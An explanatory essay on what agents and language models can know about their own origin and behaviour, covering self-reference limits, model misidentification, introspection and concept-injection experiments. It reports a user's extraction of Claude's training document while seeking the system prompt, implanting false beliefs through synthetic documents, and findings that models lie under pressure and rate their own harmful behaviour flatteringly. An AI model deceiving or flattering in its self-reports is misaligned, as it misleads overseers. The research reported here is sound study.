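According to *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements* (Breuer, 1996), a quantum measuring apparatus cannot determine whether it and the object it has measured are jointly in a superposition or in an ordinary mixture of alternatives, and it may systematically mistake a superposition for a mixture. *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) uses a very general model of physical interaction to prove a theorem that severely restricts what systems can observe about themselves.

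### Epistemic horizons

An agent may also be unable to learn the complete state of a system outside itself, because measuring the system disturbs it. Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves (2025), in *Epistemic horizons from deterministic laws*, call any such barrier to a complete account an *epistemic horizon*. They show how one can arise in a simple deterministic theory in which every system, including the agent, has positions and momenta. The agent can read its own position, like the pointer on a dial, but has no direct access to its own momentum.

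Suppose an object has position q and momentum p, and the agent measures its position with a pointer that starts at 0 with momentum m. The interaction moves the pointer to q, so the agent learns the position, but it also changes the object's momentum to p − m, and the agent doesn't know m. Measuring the object's momentum disturbs its position in a similar way. Fankhauser and colleagues prove that the agent can learn two such quantities together only if their *Poisson bracket*, a quantity from classical mechanics, is zero. It is zero for the positions of two particles, but not for the position and momentum of the same particle.

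Measuring its own momentum first would not let the agent correct for the disturbance, because it would need another pointer, whose unknown momentum would disturb the first one. A third pointer would only add another unknown.

The agent can, however, have complete knowledge of a past moment. Suppose it measures an object's momentum with one pointer and then its position with another. The agent doesn't know that the pointers have momenta of 2 and 1.

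| Time | Object's position | Object's momentum | First pointer | Second pointer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before both measurements | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Between them | 5 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| After both | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

At the end, the pointers show a momentum of 7 and a position of 5, which was the object's state between the two measurements. The agent does not know that the object started at position 3 or that its momentum is now 6.

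This horizon need not hide an agent's origin, even though the origin comes before the agent's first measurement. The agent can always measure a single quantity, such as the object's original position, if it gives up learning the original momentum. To find out who built it, the agent needs a readable label or document, not the exact position and momentum of every particle in that record. Fankhauser and colleagues also accept that an agent with direct access to its complete state could break the horizon.

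### Whether "Who made me?" is an unanswerable question

Wolpert's theorems apply whether the answer comes before or after the event. In an earlier paper, *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems*, he concludes that no computer can infallibly reconstruct the past and that any memory system must be fallible. For an agent investigating its origin, this means that its memory cannot guarantee a correct answer to every question about the past, though it could still answer most of them correctly.

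A question about the past can be unanswerable for the program being asked. In a deterministic world, yesterday's exact state fixes the answer that the invoice program gives today. If the program is asked whether yesterday's world was in one of the states that lead it to answer no, the correct answer is yes exactly when the program says no, so it cannot answer correctly.

Asking the program who made it is usually different. Suppose either firm A or firm B made the program, and each firm always puts its own name in the program's text file. Asked "Did firm A make you?" or "Did firm B make you?", the program answers by reading the file. Two possible makers and two possible questions give four possible worlds, and the program is right in all of them. It therefore infers its maker, so Wolpert's theorem cannot show that origins are unknowable.

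The program's success depends on which worlds are in U. If we add a world in which firm B puts firm A's name in the file, the program will be wrong there, so it will no longer infer its maker. But a forged record causes this failure, and an outside investigator who relied on the same file would make the same mistake.

A maker could also deliberately build programs that cannot correctly answer a question about who made them. Suppose firm A builds only programs that answer no to every question, and firm B builds only programs that answer yes. Every program will then give the wrong answer to "Did firm A make you?" This is like the box with two lights, except that the firms' design decisions, not a circuit, make the answer wrong. Anyone who knows the two firms' policies can still work out who made a program by reversing its answer.

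A complete memory is impossible for another reason. *Physical unknowables* mentions Popper's discussion of Tristram Shandy, the hero of Laurence Sterne's novel, who takes much longer to write about his life than to live it, and so falls further behind as he writes. An agent that tried to record everything it did, including its own recording, would have a similar problem. It could still record particular facts about its origin, just as Shandy can write down who his parents were.

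### Acting on a prediction and acting on a record

*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*, a preprint from August 2026, builds on Wolpert's work to propose a physical experiment that could show how a prediction made inside the world can cause its own failure. A single photon enters an interferometer, a device that splits light between two paths and recombines it. A predictor forecasts which of two detectors will register the photon. A controller then sets the phase shift on one path to 0 or π, whichever sends the photon to the detector that the predictor did not forecast.

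In the ideal version, each setting sends the photon to a particular detector with certainty, so quantum randomness plays no part. Running the experiment would therefore test the equipment more than the theorem, which has already been proved.

The preprint is more useful on how to avoid the problem. Engineers can prevent the forecast from influencing anything that affects the result during the same run. They can still record the experiment's description, audit it and use it to set up later runs. This removes one way for the predictor to fail but doesn't guarantee correct forecasts.

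A conclusion about the past cannot affect what happened in this way. If the invoice program concludes that firm A built it, nothing it does afterwards can make firm B its builder. In *The Open Universe*, Ismael uses this difference to explain why the future seems open to us and the past seems fixed.

The first limit concerns evidence. Tracks in the snow show which way a skier went, but not which way the next skier will go. The laws of classical physics work equally well in both directions of time, so they don't explain this difference. Ismael attributes it to the universe having started in a highly ordered, low-entropy state. Given that starting point, footprints, bones and melting ice cubes carry detailed information about the past, while the present contains much less such information about the future.

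The second part concerns action. An agent's choices affect its future, and a prediction about those choices can give it a reason to change them. Someone may spend all night deciding to take the cautious option, then do the opposite because their partner says, "Oh, I knew you'd do that." Ismael concludes that the agent's future is not a settled fact it has yet to discover. The agent can't fix its beliefs about that future in advance, because it can always act on them.

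This conclusion is too strong for the many ordinary predictions that an agent has no reason to overturn. Ismael also accepts that our decisions have no effect on the next eclipse. Her argument works best for predictions of choices that an agent might change after learning the prediction.

Ismael's account allows for Wolpert's theorem, which treats the past and the future alike. It holds that self-reference has no direction in time and that the asymmetry comes from the way traces accumulate. In a deterministic world, if the invoice program had answered yes today instead of no, at least some particles would have been in different places yesterday. This is why the program can't correctly answer Wolpert's contrived question about yesterday, even though the same firm could have built it whichever answer it gave.

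Self-reference therefore limits an agent's predictions of its own choices more than its knowledge of its origin. An agent can still damage its evidence about the past. The invoice program could delete the text file that names its builder. It could also guess that firm A built it, write this in its log and later mistake the entry for an independent record. The entry would then seem to support the guess without making it any more likely to be true.

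An agent may still find its origin harder to know than its next action if its maker has lost the records and the process that made it left no distinctive traces.

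## What language models know about their making and their behaviour

Developers rarely give a language model its training log, and a model can't ordinarily read its own weights. If someone asks who made it and when, its answer can come from several sources. The operator may have put the facts in the *system prompt*, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. The developer may have trained the model to state them, or the training data may include articles about the model. The model may also infer them, for instance from how much it knows about each year.

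Suppose the invoice program is a language model whose system prompt contains the sentence "Firm A built you in March." If the program repeats this, an experimenter learns only that it can read its prompt. If it still answers correctly after the experimenter deletes the prompt, training must have left some information in the weights. But the firm may have trained the model to repeat that one sentence, or the model may have inferred the answer.

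The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) uses a range of tasks to test what models know about themselves and their circumstances. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues gave these tasks to models they had trained to predict their own answers. The models improved on a task about predicting tokens (words or parts of words), which resembled their training, but not consistently on the others. A model can apparently get better at predicting its own output without learning more about its situation.

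### Models that name the wrong developer

*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) collects cases of models mistaking their own identity. Google's chatbot Bard answered yes when asked in Chinese whether Baidu had developed it, and no when asked whether Google had. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to accept that OpenAI had developed it, and OpenAI's GPT-4 identified itself as GPT-3.

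Newer models still misidentify their maker, at least under adversarial prompts. *STEMMA* (2026) used such prompts to test whether models would keep to their true identity. When models named the wrong company, they mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

A likely reason is that the web contains many conversations in which a chatbot introduces itself as a product of one of these companies. A model trained on them learns to give the same answer, and will do so unless its developer has trained it firmly enough to give the right one. A model's training data also usually can't include its own launch announcement, because the developer writes that after collecting the data. The data may include a great deal about the model's predecessor, which could explain GPT-4's mistake.

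A model's false answer about its origin may still be evidence of how it was made. If a developer trains a model on the output of another company's chatbot, the model may pick up the chatbot's name along with its style. An investigator who sees the wrong name could then suspect this kind of training, though they would need other evidence to rule out ordinary web pages as the source.

These errors are empirical and do not follow from the theorems on self-reference. Saying "Google developed me" would not have made the sentence false, and one line in Bard's system prompt could have supplied the right answer.

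Dates are another source of error. A model's *training cutoff* is the date of the latest material in its training data. A developer can train a model to state its cutoff, but the statement goes out of date if the developer later adds newer data without updating it. A model that infers its cutoff from its own knowledge will tend to guess too early, because people go on writing about events for years. Suppose an election in March produces 1,000 web pages by April and 10,000 within two years. A model with an April cutoff is trained on only the first 1,000, so the election looks like a minor event at the edge of its knowledge. An experimenter could compare what the model knows with what it states by asking about dated events without mentioning the cutoff.

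### A training text that Claude reproduced

*Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) quotes an account by Richard Weiss, a user who tried to extract Claude Opus 4.5's system prompt on the day Anthropic released the model in late 2025. The model's output sometimes included a section called "soul_overview". Weiss knew that Claude models often invented parts of their system prompts, so he generated the response ten more times. The only difference he found was one missing parenthesis. The text was about 14,000 tokens long and described Anthropic's mission and the values it wanted Claude to have.

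Amanda Askell, a philosopher on Anthropic's technical staff (Gizmodo, *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model's 'Soul'*), confirmed that the text was based on a real document. She wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples of the desired output. She added that the extracted versions were not always completely accurate, but that most were fairly faithful. Anthropic published the full document in January 2026 as Claude's constitution. By then it was over 35,000 tokens long (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*).

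Weiss's ten near-identical copies were good evidence that the model had memorised the text, provided its settings allowed some randomness, because an improvised text of that length would have varied. They were not evidence that the text was true or that Anthropic had written it, since a model can repeat a memorised short story just as accurately. Claude reproduced text from its training almost word for word, but wrongly presented it as part of its system prompt. Askell's confirmation settled where the text came from.

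The same feat would be weaker evidence now that the document is public. A later model could reproduce the text from copies on the web, even if its developer had not used the document to shape the model's character.

A developer can also train a model to give a false account of its origin. In 2025 researchers implanted false beliefs in models by training them on synthetic documents, such as invented articles, that presented false claims as true. If firm A trained the invoice program on thousands of invented pages stating that firm B built it, the program might recite them as reliably as Claude recited its constitution. Because the developer could have planted the account, the recitation is weak evidence unless something outside the model supports it, such as a training log that a third party can check.

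### Traits learned in training

Models do better with some facts about their own character. In 2025 Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* models, meaning they trained finished models further on a narrower set of examples. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) reports that models that had learned to write insecure code then described it as insecure. Models fine-tuned to take risks could also describe that tendency when asked.

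The examples showed the behaviour without describing it, so the experimenters had not taught the model its descriptions, whereas a model may have been taught to say "Anthropic trained me".

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change to a model that produces this effect. They found that one rank-1 adapter was enough. Such an adapter leaves the original weights alone and adds to a table of weights the product of one column and one row of new numbers, so a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights requires training 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million. They also reproduced nearly all of the adapter's effect on behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state. The self-descriptions were specific to each domain, with separate representations for different tasks.

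A change that makes a model choose risky options may also make words like "risky" more likely when the model describes itself. The description would then be accurate because it has the same cause as the behaviour, and the model would not need to observe its behaviour or internal state. A reliabilist could still call this knowledge if the connection holds across many traits.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned models to classify things by giving each feature a randomly chosen importance. The models could then report these importances accurately. Because the importances were random, they would be much harder to guess from general knowledge about AI models. Plunkett and colleagues noted that the models might be retrieving stored facts about themselves rather than monitoring their decisions as they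 made them.

None of this shows a model how it acquired a trait. A model that correctly describes its code as insecure might infer that someone trained it on insecure code, but it could also have learned to write insecure code from ordinary code on the web.

### Asking a model what it would do

It would be useful if a model could also predict its behaviour in untested situations. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how well models do this, using nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure, misuse and giving in to a user who wrongly disputes a correct answer. They tested six smaller models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), running the frontier models with and without extra reasoning.

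For each kind of situation, the researchers measured how often a model behaved in a certain way and asked the model to predict that rate. They also asked it to predict the rate for capable AI agents in general. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 means the predictions do not indicate which situations have higher rates.

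| What the model sees | Question about itself | Question about AI in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Seeing the test questions helped predict a model's behaviour, but asking the model about itself did not. Other models' answers about *themselves* predicted its behaviour better than its own answers did, with a correlation of 0.35. Averaging the other models' measured behaviour gave a correlation of 0.53. When Blandfort and Pawar showed a model its own past results, its predictions reached 0.19, and those of a separate model that read the same results reached 0.28.

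The failure would mean little if all AI models behaved alike, because there would be nothing individual to know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of each model's behaviour was its own. If r is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average of the others, and c is the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measurements, the individual share is

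1 − (r / c)².

With r = 0.6 and c = 0.9, for example, the share is about 56%. It was only about 4% on a test of capability, since models mostly find the same subjects hard, but about 97% on tests of whether agents follow a company's policies. On those tests a model had a lot to know about itself and mostly didn't know it. (The agents saw only the start of a long interaction, though, so part of the difficulty may have been ordinary forecasting.)

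The one consistent effect of asking models about "you" was to make their answers more flattering. Models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. The frontier models' reports about themselves were not significantly more accurate than the smaller models' reports. The frontier models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but not at identifying which tendencies were their own.

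### Binder's test for privileged access

*Introspection* means learning about one's own states in a way that is not available to someone observing one's behaviour, so an accurate self-report does not prove it. A model that correctly predicts it will refuse to help with a burglary may be inferring this from the fact that chatbots refuse such requests.

Binder and colleagues fine-tuned one model, M1, on facts about its own answers, such as whether its reply to a certain question would be an even number. They fine-tuned a second model, M2, on the same kind and number of facts about M1, then asked both to predict M1's answers in tasks that neither had trained on. If M1 predicts better even though M2 is the more capable model, M1 seems to have information about itself that the training examples did not supply.

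After training, Llama 3.1 70B correctly predicted its own behaviour 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, correctly predicted Llama's behaviour 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% when predicting its own behaviour, and Llama scored 36.6% when predicting GPT-4o's. More examples did not help GPT-4o much, as its accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on another model's answers, without telling it what it would now do in hypothetical cases. Its self-predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model only repeating what it had learned about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

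"Looking Inward" suggests that a model may predict its own behaviour by partly doing the task. Asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", it could arrive at "Fuji" without writing it out, then read off the "u". Llama can predict its own answer this way, but if GPT-4o used the same method to predict Llama's answer, it would get its own instead. This privileged access is rather limited, like finding out what you would order by reading the menu and choosing.

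Self-simulation would also explain where the method fails. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the main character's name in a story they would write, or the sentiment of a film review. Binder and colleagues did not let them write out any reasoning, and a model can't compose a whole story internally before its first word, which is a small example of the time limits on self-simulation. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

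These results fit with Blandfort and Pawar's. Binder and colleagues gave each model up to 30,000 training examples and found an advantage on very short answers. Blandfort and Pawar mostly tested models without such training, on behaviour that people might want to ask about. When they did fine-tune models on records of the models' own behaviour, self-prediction improved for the behaviour in the records, but the improvement did not transfer broadly. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

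### Comparing a model with its near twin

Song and colleagues raised a different problem with Binder's test. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so Llama may predict its own behaviour better than GPT-4o does only because it generalises from examples in the same way as the model it is predicting. A better comparison would be with a model almost identical to Llama.

Their own experiments use the fact that a language model gives every sentence a probability. For two sentences that differ by a word, one grammatical and one not, they measured the model's preference directly:

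ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

They also asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured each answer (ΔMeta). If model A can introspect, its ΔMeta should match its own ΔDirect more closely than it matches a near twin's ΔDirect. A near twin could be the same model trained from different random starting weights.

Song and colleagues tested 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, and found that a model's answers about grammar matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. The more similar two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities. The models had understood the questions, because their answers were mostly right, but those answers often disagreed with the models' own probabilities.

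This is good evidence that asking a model about grammar does not reveal the probabilities it uses to write. It doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, because their models were trained to predict their own behaviour, but their experiment would be more convincing if M2 were very similar to the model whose behaviour it predicted.

The same control counts against the simpler claim that a model can introspect on its *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), by Comsa and Shanahan, describes a Gemini model that wrote a sentence and then correctly judged whether its temperature was high or low, and counts this as introspection in a deliberately undemanding sense. But anyone can see that a sentence is strange, and *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) found that models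 judged their own temperature no better than chance and no better than other models did. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts that when a model had to write a factual sentence, it generally reported a low temperature whatever the setting was.

### What an outside observer can predict

If models are poor judges of themselves, developers might rely on observing their behaviour instead. Bellot, Richens and Everitt work out a limit to this approach too in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They consider an agent that chooses the best action according to its causal model, meaning its beliefs about what causes what, and an observer who sees its choices in some environments and wants to predict them in a new one.

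Suppose the invoice program rejects invoices without a signature. It may treat a missing signature as a cause of disputes or only as a sign of a careless supplier, and its past decisions fit both possibilities. Suppose the firm then deletes the signatures from some good suppliers' invoices. If the program treats missing signatures as a cause of disputes, it will reject these invoices too. If it treats them as a sign of carelessness and has the information that the firm deleted them, it will approve the invoices.

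Bellot and colleagues show that an observer can calculate bounds on how much better one action looks to the agent than another, and that observation alone cannot tighten these bounds. If approving looks to the agent between £20 worse and £50 better than rejecting, the observer can't rule out either choice. If the range is £10 to £50 better, the observer can rule out rejection. The result assumes a competent agent. Assuming less competence loosens the bounds, and knowing part of the agent's causal model can tighten them.

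Introspection would be useful in a case like this, because a truthful answer to "Why do you reject unsigned invoices?" could settle a question that years of decisions leave open. Nobody should rely on such an answer yet, given Blandfort and Pawar's evidence. The firm would do better to run a copy of the program on invoices with the signatures removed. The limit would then no longer apply, because the firm would have observations from the new environment.

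### Injecting a concept and asking about it

In Binder's test, researchers have to infer introspection from a difference in accuracy. In experiments he first reported in 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried manipulating a model's internal state directly to see whether its reports changed.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) sets four conditions for introspective awareness. First, the model's report of its internal state must be accurate. Second, the report must depend causally on that state. Third, the influence must be internal, so a model that infers that something is wrong from its own strange output does not qualify. Fourth, the model must represent the state as its own before reporting it, so just producing a word is not enough. Lindsey accepts that his experiments give only indirect evidence for the fourth condition.

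As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called *activations*. To find the activation pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the bread pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what it was about.

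Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and in the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, began to describe its "typical amphitheaters", and only then reported that something was odd. Across 100 trials with no injection, the released Claude models never claimed to detect one.

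A correct report is therefore strong evidence of an injection, but the absence of a report is weak evidence against one. If the chance of an injection was 50% beforehand, it is still about 44% after the model doesn't report one.

To check whether the injections simply made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey asked it unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The injections did not increase the rate of yes answers. The effect nearly vanished when Lindsey did not explain the experiment and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual. In that version, 2 of 50 injection trials suggested introspective awareness.

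Another of Lindsey's experiments tested a model's knowledge of its own recent past. He inserted the word "bread" into a reply where it made no sense, as though the model had written it. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. But when he also injected the bread pattern into the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intended and explained why. The model seems to have checked its earlier state for signs that it had meant to write the word. This is a sensible way to establish authorship, although someone can mislead the model by planting those signs.

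### How the result held up in 2026

Other groups have repeated the main finding in open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on two of the largest, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At each model's best layer, 53.9% of Qwen's coherent replies and 31.7% of Llama's reported an injection, with no false alarms in a few dozen control trials.

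The models were much worse at naming the concept. Neither named it correctly more than 14% of the time in any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" in about three cases out of four. Its wrong guesses weren't related to the right answer, as they should have been if it had partly recognized what was injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is.

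Their controls also give some reason for caution. In many layers, the models were as likely to report an injection in a different model as in themselves. Even in a layer without this problem, Qwen claimed in 29% of replies to feel as though it had hands. It reported injections more often than that, so some of the detection is real and not just a general readiness to say yes. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) could not separate detection from such a bias at all in a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. But that model could sometimes identify which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, which a bias towards yes doesn't explain.

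Macar and colleagues traced the detection through the network in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). By default, certain components in the later layers of Gemma 3 27B push the model towards answering no. An injection activates components in earlier layers, which suppress the later ones. This circuit is missing from the base model, which has only learned to predict text. The base model claimed to detect an injection in about 42% of trials without one, and no more often in trials with one. The paper also examined checkpoints from each stage of a second model's training. Real detection first appeared after *preference training*, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Training only on examples of good answers did not produce it.

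Some of the models' denials seem to be habits learned in training. When Macar and colleagues removed the part of Gemma's internal state that drives refusals, the model detected 63.8% of injections instead of 10.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, got a similar result without altering the model. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters normally denied that anyone had injected concepts earlier in the conversation. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, and false alarms rose by only 0.6%. A model's denials, like its affirmative answers, can therefore be a poor guide to what information it has.

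### Detecting a disturbance without knowing its source

Singh and colleagues accept that the models detect something, but doubt that it is an intervention on their internal states. In Lindsey's design, an injection is the only unusual event, so a model that detects only that something is odd will score as well as one that detects that someone has altered its activations.

Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often called these trials injections when they could answer only "injection" or "no injection". When the researchers added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama scored near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

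The test is fair, but a model could fail it and still introspect. Someone may know that they feel dizzy without knowing whether a drug or a fairground ride caused it. Singh and colleagues grant that real monitoring need not reveal the source of a state. But their result does undermine the claim that the models recognise injections in particular. The models are bad at identifying where a state came from, which is a small question about origin.

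Their other objection concerns Lindsey's fourth condition. A one-line rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. Its report would be accurate, internal and causally dependent on the state, but nobody would say that the rule was aware of anything. To distinguish such a rule from real self-monitoring, we need evidence about the mechanism as well as how well the model scores. Macar and colleagues' circuit provides some of that evidence, and so far it looks more like a sensitive detector than real self-monitoring.

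Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) show in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* how little a model may need to detect a change to its own activations. They altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B, a model whose developer has published its training checkpoints, which sentence it was. They also trained a simple linear classifier to identify the altered sentence from the model's activations just before it answered.

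| Stage of training | Classifier correct | Model correct |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The classifier could extract the information long before the model could report it. Even in a network with random, untrained weights, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time, well above chance. It is unclear whether the finished model uses the same information as the classifier. The finished model's score also depended heavily on the conditions, dropping to 37.7% when the injection came a few layers later. Still, the problem is easy to solve from the activations, so a model's success at it is weak evidence that the model can report anything harder to find, such as its reasons for a decision.

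### Telling knowledge from a trained report

A model can know a fact about itself without having introspected. If Anthropic reliably trains its models to name Anthropic, a reliabilist can say that Claude knows who made it, much as a person knows their date of birth from their parents. The worry is the one Lackey raised about Quinn, who would have believed Kevin whatever Kevin said. If a model would name the same developer just as confidently had the training documents been false, its answer is evidence of what the documents said.

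To test whether a model's account of its training depends on the training itself or only on documents describing it, a firm can vary the training and keep the documents the same. Suppose it makes two copies of one base model. It trains the first on answers written by people and the second on answers written by another AI system, matched for subject and length. It also trains both on the same statement, that people wrote all the answers. If both copies repeat the statement equally often, they are reporting what they were trained to say. If the second copy tends to disagree, something about its actual training has influenced its answer.

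The firm would then have to show some of each copy's ordinary output to an outside model. If the outside model can tell the copies apart just as well, the second copy may only have recognised the style of its own writing. It would still have real knowledge of how it was made, but it would have inferred that knowledge from evidence. The result would point to introspection only if the copy did better than the outside model, and preferably better than a near twin of itself too.

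The trait experiments come closest to this design, because the researchers changed a model's behaviour and left the model to describe it. Lindsey's injections also change the fact while keeping the text fixed, but that fact is a momentary state of the network. None of these experiments applies the full set of controls to a fact about a model's origin.
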